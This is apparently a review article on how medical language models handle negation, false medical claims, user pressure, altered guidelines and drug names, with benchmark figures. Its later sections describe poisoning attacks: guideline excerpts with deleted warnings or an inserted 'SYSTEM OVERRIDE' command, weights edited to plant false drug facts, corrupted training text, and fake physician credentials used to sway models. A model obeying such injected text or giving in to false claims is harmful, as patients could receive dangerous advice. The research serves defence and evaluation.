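$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum \bigl(1 - |f(x_b) - f(x_c)|\bigr)$$

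over the $M$ pairs in which the correct answer stayed the same. With only two possible answers, faithfulness is 1 minus the rate of what *MamaBench* calls diagnostic fixation. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both scores. A model that changes its answer every time gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for consistency.

The 25 systems averaged 0.719 for faithfulness and 0.67 for consistency. A GPT-4 system had the highest faithfulness, 0.95, meaning it nearly always changed its answer when the meaning was reversed. Its consistency was only 0.78, because it also changed its answer in 22% of cases where the meaning was the same. A system built on BART, an older and smaller model, had a faithfulness of 0.03. It scored 0.66 on the original statements, higher than three other systems, so that score alone would not have revealed the failure.

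High faithfulness may partly reflect a bias towards answering "contradicts". Most of the reversals change the correct answer from "follows" to "contradicts", so a system with that bias gets some of them right whether or not it detects the edit. The reversals also rarely depend on the word "no", as in the example of the year, and the published results don't separate the types of edit. The systems tested date from early 2024 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models.

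The best evidence on recent models is general, not medical. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in ordinary and negated forms, such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" They drew the questions from six collections on facts, logic and images. When a model answered the ordinary form correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated form 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

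These rates probably don't apply to clinical notes. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may be treating the "not" as a mistake. In a clinical case, the "no" is usually in the notes, and the question is an ordinary one. But the study, from October 2026, shows that recent commercial models can still mishandle a simple "not".

The pneumonia example inserts "no" before a finding in a patient's vignette, has a clinician confirm the new answer, and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. None of the three tests above does this, so how often current models fail this kind of test is still largely unknown.

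### Findings that are not in the image

ProbMed, the image test by Yan and colleagues, comes closer to testing the third skill, because half of its questions suggest a finding that the image doesn't show. It has 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The questions come in pairs, and for the second question in each pair, a program picked a condition, position, organ or type of scan that doesn't apply to the image. Yan and colleagues call these "negation questions", although they need not contain a negative word. They also ask directly ("Is there an effusion?"), so they are less leading than a question that assumes there is an effusion.

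Scoring in pairs also exposes a model that merely tends to answer "yes". Let $p$ be the share of real findings that a model confirms and $q$ the share of absent findings that it confirms. Its accuracy on single questions is $(p + 1 - q)/2$. If its two answers in a pair are independent, it gets both right with probability $p(1 - q)$.

| Invented model | "Yes" to real findings | "Yes" to absent findings | Single questions right | Pairs right |
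|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Leans towards "yes" | 95% | 65% | 65% | 33% |
| Has no leaning | 65% | 35% | 65% | 42% |

Pairs of questions can separate the first two models from each other, and the last two, but single questions cannot. In the real results, LLaVA-v1, a general model for images and text, got 48.54% of single questions about findings on chest CT scans right, which is about chance. It got all the questions about an image's findings right in only 0.36% of cases, compared with 32.69% expected from guessing. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time would produce this pattern.

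The stronger models also did badly on findings. GPT-4o got all the finding questions about an image right in 29.30% of cases, GPT-4V in 35.19% and Gemini Pro in 27.93%, all below the chance level of 35.67%. Chance differs from the 25% for a simple pair because the number of questions per image varies, and it is 32.13% across the whole collection. On the position of a finding, GPT-4o scored 24.06%, compared with 36.48% for chance.

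Yan and colleagues also wrote 118 question pairs by hand for an older image collection, VQA-RAD. Many of these simply negate the original question, so they test negation better than ProbMed does. GPT-4o got 69.91% of the single questions and 55.08% of the pairs right, while LLaVA-Med-v1 got 43.22% and 3.38%. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Choosing "No consolidation" when there is consolidation

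*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a different failure. A model is shown a chest X-ray and asked which finding is present. It has three options: the finding that is there, the same finding with "No" in front, and some other finding. Random guessing would pick each option a third of the time, giving 33% accuracy. The main test has 235 questions.

| Model | Correct | Chose "No X" | Correct after the repair |
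|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 31.49% | 153 (65%) | 96.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.21% | 153 (65%) | 95.32% |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.91% | 105 (45%) | 96.60% |
| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 25 (11%) | 73.19% |

MedGemma 4B and Qwen2.5-VL denied a visible finding about twice as often as random guessing would. A much larger run, with 135,754 questions, gave nearly the same rates for these two models, so the result isn't due to a small sample. LLaVA-Med didn't show this pattern and never chose the "No" option in the main test.

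Fang and colleagues then replaced the "No" option with another finding that was absent from the X-ray, using 210 matched questions. Accuracy rose from 30.00% to 56.67% for MedGemma 4B and from 30.00% to 46.19% for Qwen2.5-VL. The negated option caused many of their errors, but even without it, both models often failed to identify what was on the X-ray. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.38% to 45.71%.

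Asking the models to reason step by step helped only partly. The number of "No X" choices fell from 153 to 122 for MedGemma 4B and to 57 for Qwen2.5-VL. On questions about which finding is *absent*, the same instruction raised LLaVA-Med's "No X" errors from 42 to 446 out of 507. Those errors are much less worrying, though. If an X-ray shows no oedema and the model answers "No edema" instead of the expected "Edema", the answer breaks the required format but is true of the patient.

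The last column of the table shows the effect of QCCV-Neg, a repair that runs after the model has answered. It acts only if exactly one option is negated, the model chose that option, the question clearly asks for a present or an absent finding, and one other option names the same finding without the "No". It then switches the answer to that other option. It doesn't require retraining the model or processing the image again.

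The repaired scores overstate how well the model performs. In this test, the correct answer is always the finding that appears both with and without "No", so a program that picked that finding every time would score 100% without seeing any X-rays. QCCV-Neg relies on the same pattern. Its 96.60% score measures how well the rule fits the test's format and doesn't measure whether the model has become better at reading X-rays. If an X-ray showed no consolidation and a badly written question still asked which finding was present, the rule could turn a true "No consolidation" into a false "Consolidation". The rule is useful for showing how many errors came from the negated option, but it would be risky as a safeguard in a clinic.

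### Why do models get negation wrong?

One common explanation is that the model links words that often occur together and gives too little weight to a "no" among them. Fever, cough and consolidation would then suggest pneumonia even in a report that says "no consolidation". *Counting Clues* (2025) shows that such a shortcut can work on exam questions. Its method has GPT-4o pick out a few key concepts from a MedQA question, then chooses a diagnosis by counting how often concepts occur together in a large body of text. This method can match a language model. Only 16 of the 719 questions had a negated concept among those GPT-4o picked out, and removing the limit on the number of concepts raised this to 44.

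So a high score on MedQA is weak evidence that a model understands negation. But this doesn't show that language models work by counting words, since GPT-4o selected the concepts and may have left out the negated ones because it recognized that they were absent.

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models and found that the word "not" produced a similar change across many questions. This change weakened the original answer and strengthened an alternative of the same kind, such as another city. When the researchers removed it from Gemma 3 12B, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of cases. These results count against the idea that models simply overlook the "not", though its effect was sometimes too weak to change the answer. Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and the paper proposes a training method that corrects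 confident answers more strongly. If medical questions work the same way, negation should most often fail to change the answer in textbook cases, where everything else in the vignette points to one disease. Adding the same "no" to typical and atypical cases could test this fairly easily.

Answer bias is another explanation, and it fits LLaVA-v1's near-constant answers well. Yoon and colleagues found a subtler form, in which a model favours one answer to negated questions and often fails when it should reject that answer. But the bias doesn't always favour "yes". Of GPT-4V's errors about findings in ProbMed, 51.69% were denials of a real finding and 42.12% were acceptances of an absent one. MedGemma 4B chose "No X" 153 times and the correct finding 74 times, whereas a model that ignored the "No" should have chosen them about equally often. Perhaps the model prefers phrases such as "no consolidation"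 simply because they are so common in radiology reports, but that is a guess.

Weaker models made some of their errors on images because they couldn't recognize the findings well, which has little to do with language. When Yan and colleagues gave these models a description of each image written by GPT-4o, their accuracy rose by 9.44 points on average.

Negation is common in clinical notes, and about one finding in five in the i2b2 collection is negated. If models have had too few training examples, the shortage may be of examples in which a negation changes the answer to a question. In the contest that Jullien and colleagues ran, systems with extra training data scored 0.132 higher on faithfulness, while those trained only on the contest's own data, which had no altered statements, did worst on average. The teams also used different models, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap.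 Several teams had made their own training examples with edits like those in the test, and Jullien and colleagues warn that such systems may perform less well on kinds of edit absent from their training data.

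## What happens when the model is given false medical claims?

A false medical claim, such as "amoxicillin is safe for people who are allergic to penicillin", is wrong about medicine in general, whereas a false allergy entry is wrong about one patient. A model could reject the claim without any information about a particular patient, because it contradicts what the model learned in training. But medical advice changes, and a statement that contradicts the model's training may simply be newer. A model that rejects every such statement will miss real advances, but if it accepts them all, it will repeat any errors they contain.

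### False assumptions in patients' questions

Patients often express a false belief indirectly, by asking a question that only makes sense if the belief is true. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old woman with diabetes who has a red, injured toe and asks how best to take out a splinter. Her question assumes she can treat the toe at home, but she needs a doctor to examine it immediately.

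To find real questions of this kind, the team started with 33,090 exchanges between patients and verified clinicians on a Reddit forum. GPT-5 summarised the question that each patient asked and, separately, the question that the clinician seemed to be answering. If the two differed substantially, GPT-5 listed the false assumptions that the clinician had corrected. This produced 1,103 questions. A physician checked 300 of the cases that GPT-5 had flagged and rejected only 7. (Some of the assumptions concern the patient rather than medicine, such as a resting heart rate of 20 from a faulty wearable device.)

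Five models then answered 100 of the questions. The researchers scored whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the requested advice, which amounts to adopting the assumption. Physicians wrote a separate adoption criterion for each question, such as whether the reply about the injured toe described how to remove a splinter.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the advice anyway | Gave the advice even when told which assumptions were false |
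|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5 corrected the patient in 88 of its 100 replies and gave unsafe advice in 73, so at least 61 replies did both. At most 27 corrected the patient without giving the unsafe advice. For Claude Opus 4.5, that maximum is 40.

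The last column suggests that much of the problem comes after detection. Even when the prompt listed the false assumptions, GPT-5 gave the advice in 60% of cases. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly reports that models didn't reliably resist illogical requests about drugs, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the flaw. Giving the models passages from medical texts had mixed effects. MedGemma's adoption rate fell from 74% to 43%, but its correction rate also fell, from 71% to 36%.

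The adoption criterion is strict, because a reply that sends the woman to the emergency department still fails if it then explains splinter removal. Some of those replies may do little harm. But physicians who read ten GPT-5 replies containing a correction found that in three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and a worried patient could easily miss it.

A clinician chose to redirect every question in the set, so the test can't measure false alarms. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) measures them with 150 control questions that physicians confirmed do not rest on a false belief, alongside 585 questions about cancer that do. No model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false belief more than 43% of the time. Cautionary prompts, refined with an automatic method called GEPA, raised this to 80%, but the model then wrongly flagged 41% of the control questions as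 resting on false beliefs, and scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

A false alarm rate that high matters a lot if most questions are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients hold a false belief. At these rates, the cautious model would correct 80 of them and wrongly object to questions from 369 of the other 900, so 82% of its objections would be mistaken. Rates in practice would differ because the researchers built the 585 questions to be hard for models. That difficulty probably also helps explain why GPT-5 did so much better on the Reddit questions, where correcting any one of several assumptions was enough. It seems no one has published a repeat of either test on models released in 2026.

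### When the user insists

Some users state a false claim openly, and others raise it after the model has given a correct answer. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, compared the two situations, using 500 questions drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites. For each question, a language model wrote one plausible false claim, which a physician checked. The researchers then varied four things:

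- whether the claim came with the question or as a challenge to a correct answer;
- whether the user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson;
- whether the user offered no source, one invented article, or invented guidelines from a fictitious organisation;
- whether the developer's instructions to the model contained the correct answer.

These make 48 combinations. With 500 questions, five open models and ten repetitions, the total is 1.2 million trials. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

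| When the user makes the claim | No source | One invented article | Invented guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

Fabricated sources made the models more likely to accept the user's false claim when the sources came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two models. When fake sources were present, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed the user's claim and evidence after a challenge, compared with 18.2% when the question, claim and sources arrived together. This may be because a model that has already answered can use its second reply to check the source.

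The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-72B gave in 7.91% of the time when the challenge cited no source, 12.55% when it cited one invented article, and 7.90% when it cited invented guidelines. Still, it seems that a bare "you are wrong" can be at least as effective as a forged citation. When the two models spent more than 40% of their reasoning on their own earlier answer, they gave in about 77% of the time. This doesn't show which causes which, and the paper acknowledges that the reasoning traces may not reflect how the models actually reach their answers.

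When users challenged an answer, those who claimed to be physicians had 2.62 times laypeople's odds of success. Deferring to physicians can be reasonable, since they are right about medicine more often than laypeople. But anyone can type "as a board-certified physician", so the system should give that claim little weight unless it has verified it.

Giving the models the correct answer in advance cut the rate at which they accepted false claims from 3.73% to 1.34% when the claim came with the question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% after a challenge. The type of question mattered more. Models accepted false claims on 16.6% of questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other types, perhaps because they recall figures less firmly than they recall how a disease works.

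These rates are much lower than those in *Cancer-Myth*, but they come from simple questions with one verified answer. They also vary widely between models. After a challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in 14.12% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 0.41%. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the replies, including its own, though its grades agreed well with two people's on a sample. The study includes no closed models such as Claude or Gemini. *SycEval*, an earlier test of three closed models, found that they gave in more often when the claim came with the question than when it came later as a challenge, so the finding that challenges are more dangerous may not apply to closed models.

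### False claims in discharge notes and social media posts

Records that a model summarises contain claims that its user didn't make. Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on the test of invented details, studied such claims in *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They had two physicians add one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also selected 140 health myths from public forums and wrote simulated vignettes containing false claims.

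The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma, with more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's announcement instead mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.) Although the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, they accepted the false claim in about 32% of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts.

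Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording matters more to these models than whether it is true. The gap between notes and posts is weak evidence for this, because the claims also differed. The forum myths included rectal garlic and foods that supposedly replace prescription anticoagulants. Models may have learned from the many websites that debunk myths like these. The false recommendations in the notes included cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it, and a busy doctor might miss some of these too. Acceptance was also low for the simulated vignettes, even though they were clinical texts like the notes. Testing the same claim in a discharge note and a forum post would separate the effect of the style from that of the claim.

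Another comparison in the study gives better evidence on wording. The researchers kept the claim the same and changed the argument for it. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. Adding that a senior clinician endorsed it raised acceptance, as did a warning that ignoring it could have serious consequences. The effect of authority fits the results for users who claimed to be physicians. It also appears in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, where attributing a wrong diagnosis to a specialist nearly tripled the odds that models accepted it. It is less clear why popularity lowered acceptance. Perhaps phrases such as "many people believe" often introduce a correction in the text that models learn from.

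GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, the best usable result, while the worst model accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) averaged more than 45%, and those with over 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces the journal's comment, reports that models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. One of these medical models, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

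None of these accounts of the study reports how often the models rejected true recommendations, so GPT-4o's 10.6% could reflect an ability to tell true claims from false ones, a tendency to reject claims in general, or some of each. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on 2026 models.

### Altered guidelines and rewritten research

Many medical systems give the model passages from guidelines or research papers and ask it to base its answer on them. This approach, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to fill gaps in the model's knowledge, and it works only if the passages are sound.

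In 2024, *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* tested Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral on 2,400 questions. The models answered without any supporting text, with extracts from research abstracts, and with extracts that a language model had rewritten to support the wrong answer. They answered 54% to 65% of questions correctly without extracts and 78% to 80% with the true ones. With false extracts, their average accuracy was 16% to 19%. When Llama wrote the false extracts, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell to between 4% and 6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the models followed the false text almost every time.

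However, *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* used a prompt that told the models they could assume the extracts were accurate, so a model that rejected the false extracts would have been disobeying its instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these models can recognize a reversed finding. It does show how risky such an instruction is. A hospital might add it so that the model follows local policy, but it also tells the model to ignore a warning sign in the text.

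In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a February 2026 preprint, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues tested whether models could tell authentic medical guidelines from altered ones. They wrote 500 vignettes of emergency and hospital patients, each with a clinical question. For each vignette, the models received an authentic guideline excerpt and a copy with one alteration, in random order, and had to pick the more trustworthy version. "Agentic" systems choose sources and carry out steps on their own, but the models here only made this one choice. Across 10,500 choices, the 21 models picked the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

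The models' choices depended heavily on the order of the two versions. Models picked the authentic version 82.3% of the time when it came first, but they also picked the altered version 63.3% of the time when it came first. They therefore chose the first version only 19 percentage points more often when it was authentic than when it was altered. For a model that always picked the authentic version, the difference would be 100 points. GPT-4o-mini picked whichever version came first in 95.6% of cases.

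The preprint also gives failure rates for each type of alteration.

| Alteration | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong patient group | 49.9% |
| False endorsement added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Command to the model inserted | 43.8% |
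| Fake citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

The exact rates are uncertain because the counts behind them add up to 12,002 choices, but the models made only 10,500. The broad ordering is still plausible. A label such as "archived" is visible on the page, but a model can detect a missing warning only by comparing the two versions or having already learned that the warning belongs there. Removing a warning is also among the most dangerous changes. If the guideline for the woman with pneumonia lost its line about penicillin allergy, everything left in it could still be true.

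In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent or not meaningfully different. Missed differences may be simple to fix, because ordinary software can list every difference between two texts before the model processes them. The model would still have to choose which version to rely on, but the list would include the deleted line.

Models that reason at length before answering were 71.2% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the others. The best, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2% but fell below 50% on missing warnings and changed doses. The test forced every model to pick one version. It gave no credit for an answer such as "these differ on allergies, please check the original", which would be more useful than a correct guess.

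### False facts planted inside the model

In the 2023 preprint *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues altered a model's weights to plant false facts about drugs and diseases, for example by making it link insulin with low blood sugar instead of high. Across 1,038 such facts, the share for which the model rated the false ending of a sentence as likelier than the true one rose from 2.4% to 99.7%, while its general language performance stayed the same. The model only had to complete sentences, so the work doesn't test falsified patient histories. The published version adds a test on medical exam questions, in which planted facts changed 36.0% of Llama 3 8B's answers, but the researchers didn't alter the questions. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, corrupted the training text instead. According to NYU Langone,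 replacing as little as 0.001% of it with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In both studies the falsehood is in the model before anyone types a question, so checking the prompt or the patient's record won't reveal it.

### How could a model tell a new guideline from a forged one?

Suppose a model learned in training that a certain drug is the first choice for a disease, and it then receives a guideline that recommends another. The model should follow the guideline if it is genuine and recent, but not if it is forged. A genuine guideline and a forged one would contradict the model's training in the same way, and a competent forger can copy the official style, so the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

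Knowing where the document came from would help much more. Write $C$ for "the advice has really changed" and $D$ for "a document saying so turns up". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(D \mid C)\,P(C) + P(D \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a piece of medical advice has changed since the model was trained, and that a search would find the new guideline 90% of the time if it had. In a carefully maintained hospital library, a false document reporting a change might turn up once in 1,000 searches, so a reported change would have about a 95% chance of being real. On the open web, where a false document might turn up once in ten searches, the chance would be only about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they show that it can be reasonable to believe a claim from one source and doubt the same claim from another.

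A model's greater trust in discharge notes than in Reddit posts could therefore be partly reasonable. But a model that infers the source from the writing style can be misled, because anyone can imitate that style. The system that fetches a document usually knows its address and when it was retrieved, and could pass this information to the model separately from the text. An issuing body could also publish a digital fingerprint of each guideline, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single word. The 2023 preprint by Han and colleagues proposes the same kind of check for model weights. Checking a guideline's fingerprint would catch a deleted allergy warning that the models in the guideline test missed, but it would not show whether the guideline is still current or its advice is right.

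Where the origin is uncertain, the content offers some clues:

- **What kind of fact has changed.** A committee can change which antibiotic it recommends first, but it can't change the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- **Whether anyone else reports the change.** A major reversal should appear in other sources that didn't copy it from the same document, and it should cite research that a reader can find.
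- **Whether the text addresses the software.** A genuine guideline has no reason to contain "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", yet models in the guideline test chose versions with such commands about 44% of the time.

None of these clues is conclusive. Even a missing allergy warning can reflect a real change in guidance. Doctors long avoided cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, in many patients with a penicillin allergy, but newer guidance has relaxed that restriction. A model that treated every relaxed warning as false would keep giving the old advice.

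To measure this properly, a test would need both real guideline changes made after the model was trained and forgeries that look similar. It would then count how often the model follows the forgeries and how often it rejects the real changes. The studies above mostly measure only how often models accept falsehoods, and the controls in *Cancer-Myth* are ordinary questions that contain no new guidance.

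When a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it should tell the user about the conflict and consider which mistake would be worse. If it retrieves a document that permits amoxicillin after penicillin anaphylaxis, a good reply for the woman with pneumonia would be: "This document contradicts long-standing advice, and I can't confirm who issued it. Please check the original before giving her amoxicillin. Doxycycline is not a penicillin and may be an option in the meantime." Following a forged document could kill her, while she would probably lose little by taking another suitable antibiotic, even if the document is genuine.

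## Does it matter which name a drug is called by?

Pharmacies sell the blood pressure drug lisinopril under its generic name, which any manufacturer may use, and under brand names such as Zestril, which belong to one company. Swapping one for the other is a meaning-preserving change. (Putting in a different drug or a misspelled name is another kind of test.)

### How drugs get their names

The World Health Organization approves generic drug names for international use and gives drugs of the same class a shared part, called a stem. Propranolol, atenolol and metoprolol end in "-olol" because they are beta blockers, which slow the heart. The American Medical Association publishes a list of 655 such word parts. A pharmacist can therefore often, but not always, guess what an unfamiliar drug does from its name. Stanozolol, for example, also ends in "-olol" but is an anabolic steroid.

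Companies choose brand names to be memorable, and these names usually lack the stem. The name "Tenormin", for example, doesn't show that the drug is atenolol. Patients read the brand name on the box and in advertisements, while doctors learn the generic name, which covers every manufacturer's version. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found the same divide in models' replies. Among replies that named sertraline, 35.3% of those to patients used its brand name, Zoloft, compared with 16.5% of those to clinicians.

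### Rewriting exam questions with brand names

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first systematic test of drug-name swaps. Its question set, RABBITS, was built from MedQA and MedMCQA.

The team started with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US government database of drug names. They removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and had a program make the swaps. Two physicians then found many errors. The program had replaced half of a combination drug's name with a brand name, producing "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". It had also used veterinary brands, and had given intravenous drugs the brand names of skin creams. The team filtered the names further with language models, and a physician picked one brand for each generic name, leaving 525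 pairs. The team ran the swaps again, and the two physicians removed every question that had become ambiguous or inconsistent.

This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. The exams use generic names so consistently that only 29 swaps from brand to generic were possible, compared with 1,442 from generic to brand. The published scores therefore cover only generic-to-brand swaps.

The team tested 23 models, all from June 2024 or earlier. The table shows accuracy with generic names and then with brand names.

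| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.21% → 88.36% | 90.52% → 86.49% | −2.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.71% → 83.33% | 86.49% → 79.89% | −4.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.13% → 72.75% | 78.16% → 66.67% | −6.93 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.47% → 53.44% | 72.41% → 60.34% | −8.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.30% → 96.03% | 98.28% → 97.70% | −0.42 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.63% → 73.02% | 68.10% → 73.85% | +4.07 |
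| Mean change, all 23 (calculated) | −2.4 | −5.4 | −3.9 |

Gallifant and colleagues summarise this as a consistent drop of 1 to 10%, which slightly overstates the consistency, since two models improved and two others lost less than half a point. The samples are also small, and GPT-4o's loss on MedQA amounts to seven questions.

GPT-3.5's score is also odd because it beat GPT-4o, a stronger and newer model, by almost seven points on the original questions. GPT-3.5 may have memorised the questions, or there may have been a scoring error. Either way, its tiny drop is poor evidence that it handles brand names well.

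### Had the models memorised the questions?

If a model learned an exam question along with its answer, its score partly measures memory, and a question with one word changed might no longer match what the model learned. Gallifant and colleagues checked for such leaks by searching Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens of training text, for eight-word sequences from the questions. They found overlaps for 99.21% of the MedQA test questions and 34.13% of the MedMCQA ones.

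This is good evidence that exam material circulates in training text, but the percentages may be too high. The nine-word phrase "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" appears in many exam questions, so some matches may be only stock phrases. The paper also acknowledges that the 23 models weren't necessarily trained on Dolma.

A bigger problem is that if the drop came from disrupting memorised questions, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, the more heavily leaked collection. Instead, MedQA lost 2.4 points on average and MedMCQA lost 5.4. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the leak explains this difference. That could be right if a model recognises a long, memorised vignette despite one changed word, but then memorisation limits the drop and can't also be its cause.

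A simpler possible explanation for the difference between the collections is that MedMCQA questions are much shorter than MedQA questions, and many have drug names as answers. A model that does not reliably recognize a brand name then has little other information to use.

The team also tested OLMo 1.7 7B, a model trained only on Dolma. Its accuracy did not drop on MedQA and fell about 3 points on MedMCQA. But it scored only 31.22% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so its score there had little room to fall.

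The best evidence for memorisation comes from versions of Llama 3 with extra medical training. The basic 8B model fell from 60% to 53% after the swap, and one version with extra training fell from 85% to 70%. The extra training therefore added 25 points on the original questions but only 17 on the rewritten ones, which suggests that some of what the model learned was tied to the exact wording. This doesn't prove that it memorised test questions, because training on thousands of similar questions with generic names could have the same effect.

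### Do models know brand names less well?

Language models appear to be very good at recognising drug names. In a separate multiple-choice quiz on the swapped drugs, the larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy. *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* describes a language-model search that recognised 2,037 of 2,141 US brand names (95.14%).

But matching two names is easier than using a brand name in a clinical problem, where the model has to recall the drug's effects, risks and interactions. Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times, though the gap is probably smaller for the brands in the test because the full brand list includes many obscure products. A model that can match two names may still write as if they were different drugs. *When Helpfulness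 Backfires* took name pairs from RABBITS and asked models to write advice that treated the two names as different drugs, and GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases.

*Reliability of large language model knowledge*, a related study of cancer drugs by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, used newly written patient cases, which the models could not have memorised. The three GPT models, from 2024 or earlier, detected drug interactions about equally well with brand or generic names. But accuracy was below 26% throughout, too low for the test to show much of a difference even if brand names are a handicap.

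So a drop after the swap shows that the model depends on the name, but not why. Both causes are plausible, and their shares are unknown. Two fairly simple tests would help:

- **Write new questions.** If a clinician writes a question after the model's training has ended and produces a version with each name, a drop can't come from memorising that question.
- **Swap in the other direction.** For questions that originally used brand names, memorisation predicts that a generic name will hurt, while weak knowledge of brands predicts that it will help.

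There is also a third possible cause. Replacing "atenolol" with "Tenormin" removes the "-olol", and some models may have been relying on exactly that.

### Guessing from the ending

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models infer from these endings. They compared real drug names with two kinds of invented name. "Dimicillin" joins a made-up beginning to the real ending "-cillin", while "dimiglimto" is entirely made up. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had to choose a definition for each name or say that the drug does not exist. The models also answered questions about whether each drug treats a given condition.

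The models accepted made-up names like "dimicillin" as real drugs more readily than nonsense words, and often described a plausible antibiotic. Some also treated "tablecillin" as a drug. Prompting the models to reason before answering reduced these errors but made them slightly more likely to reject real drugs.

An invented drug shows that a model *can* guess from the ending. To find out whether it does so for real drugs, Mo and colleagues measured the probability $p$ that a model gives to the right definition as they replaced parts of the name. The share that comes from the ending alone is

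$$\text{ending score} = \frac{p(\text{dimicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}{p(\text{ampicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}.$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.70 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The score is (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so three quarters of the apparent knowledge of ampicillin remains when only "-cillin" is kept. A similar score covers the beginning of the name, and the remainder is knowledge that appears only with the complete name. The team averaged each score over ten made-up replacements.

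The analysis covered 653 drugs and three small open models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ending of the name was the main source for 206 drugs and the whole name for 157. For another 250, the model didn't reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. The corresponding numbers for OLMo 3 7B were 120, 115 and 384. When the question was about treating a condition, the whole name was the main source more often than the ending, for 187 drugs against 110 in Qwen and 172 against 80 in OLMo.

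Guessing from the ending of a drug's name is reasonable, since the naming system is designed to allow it. In the definition task, guessing worked almost as well as knowing the drug. It fails when drugs that share an ending differ in ways that matter to the patient. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is what naphazoline does. The model also attributed trial results from other "-ciclib" drugs to seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug.

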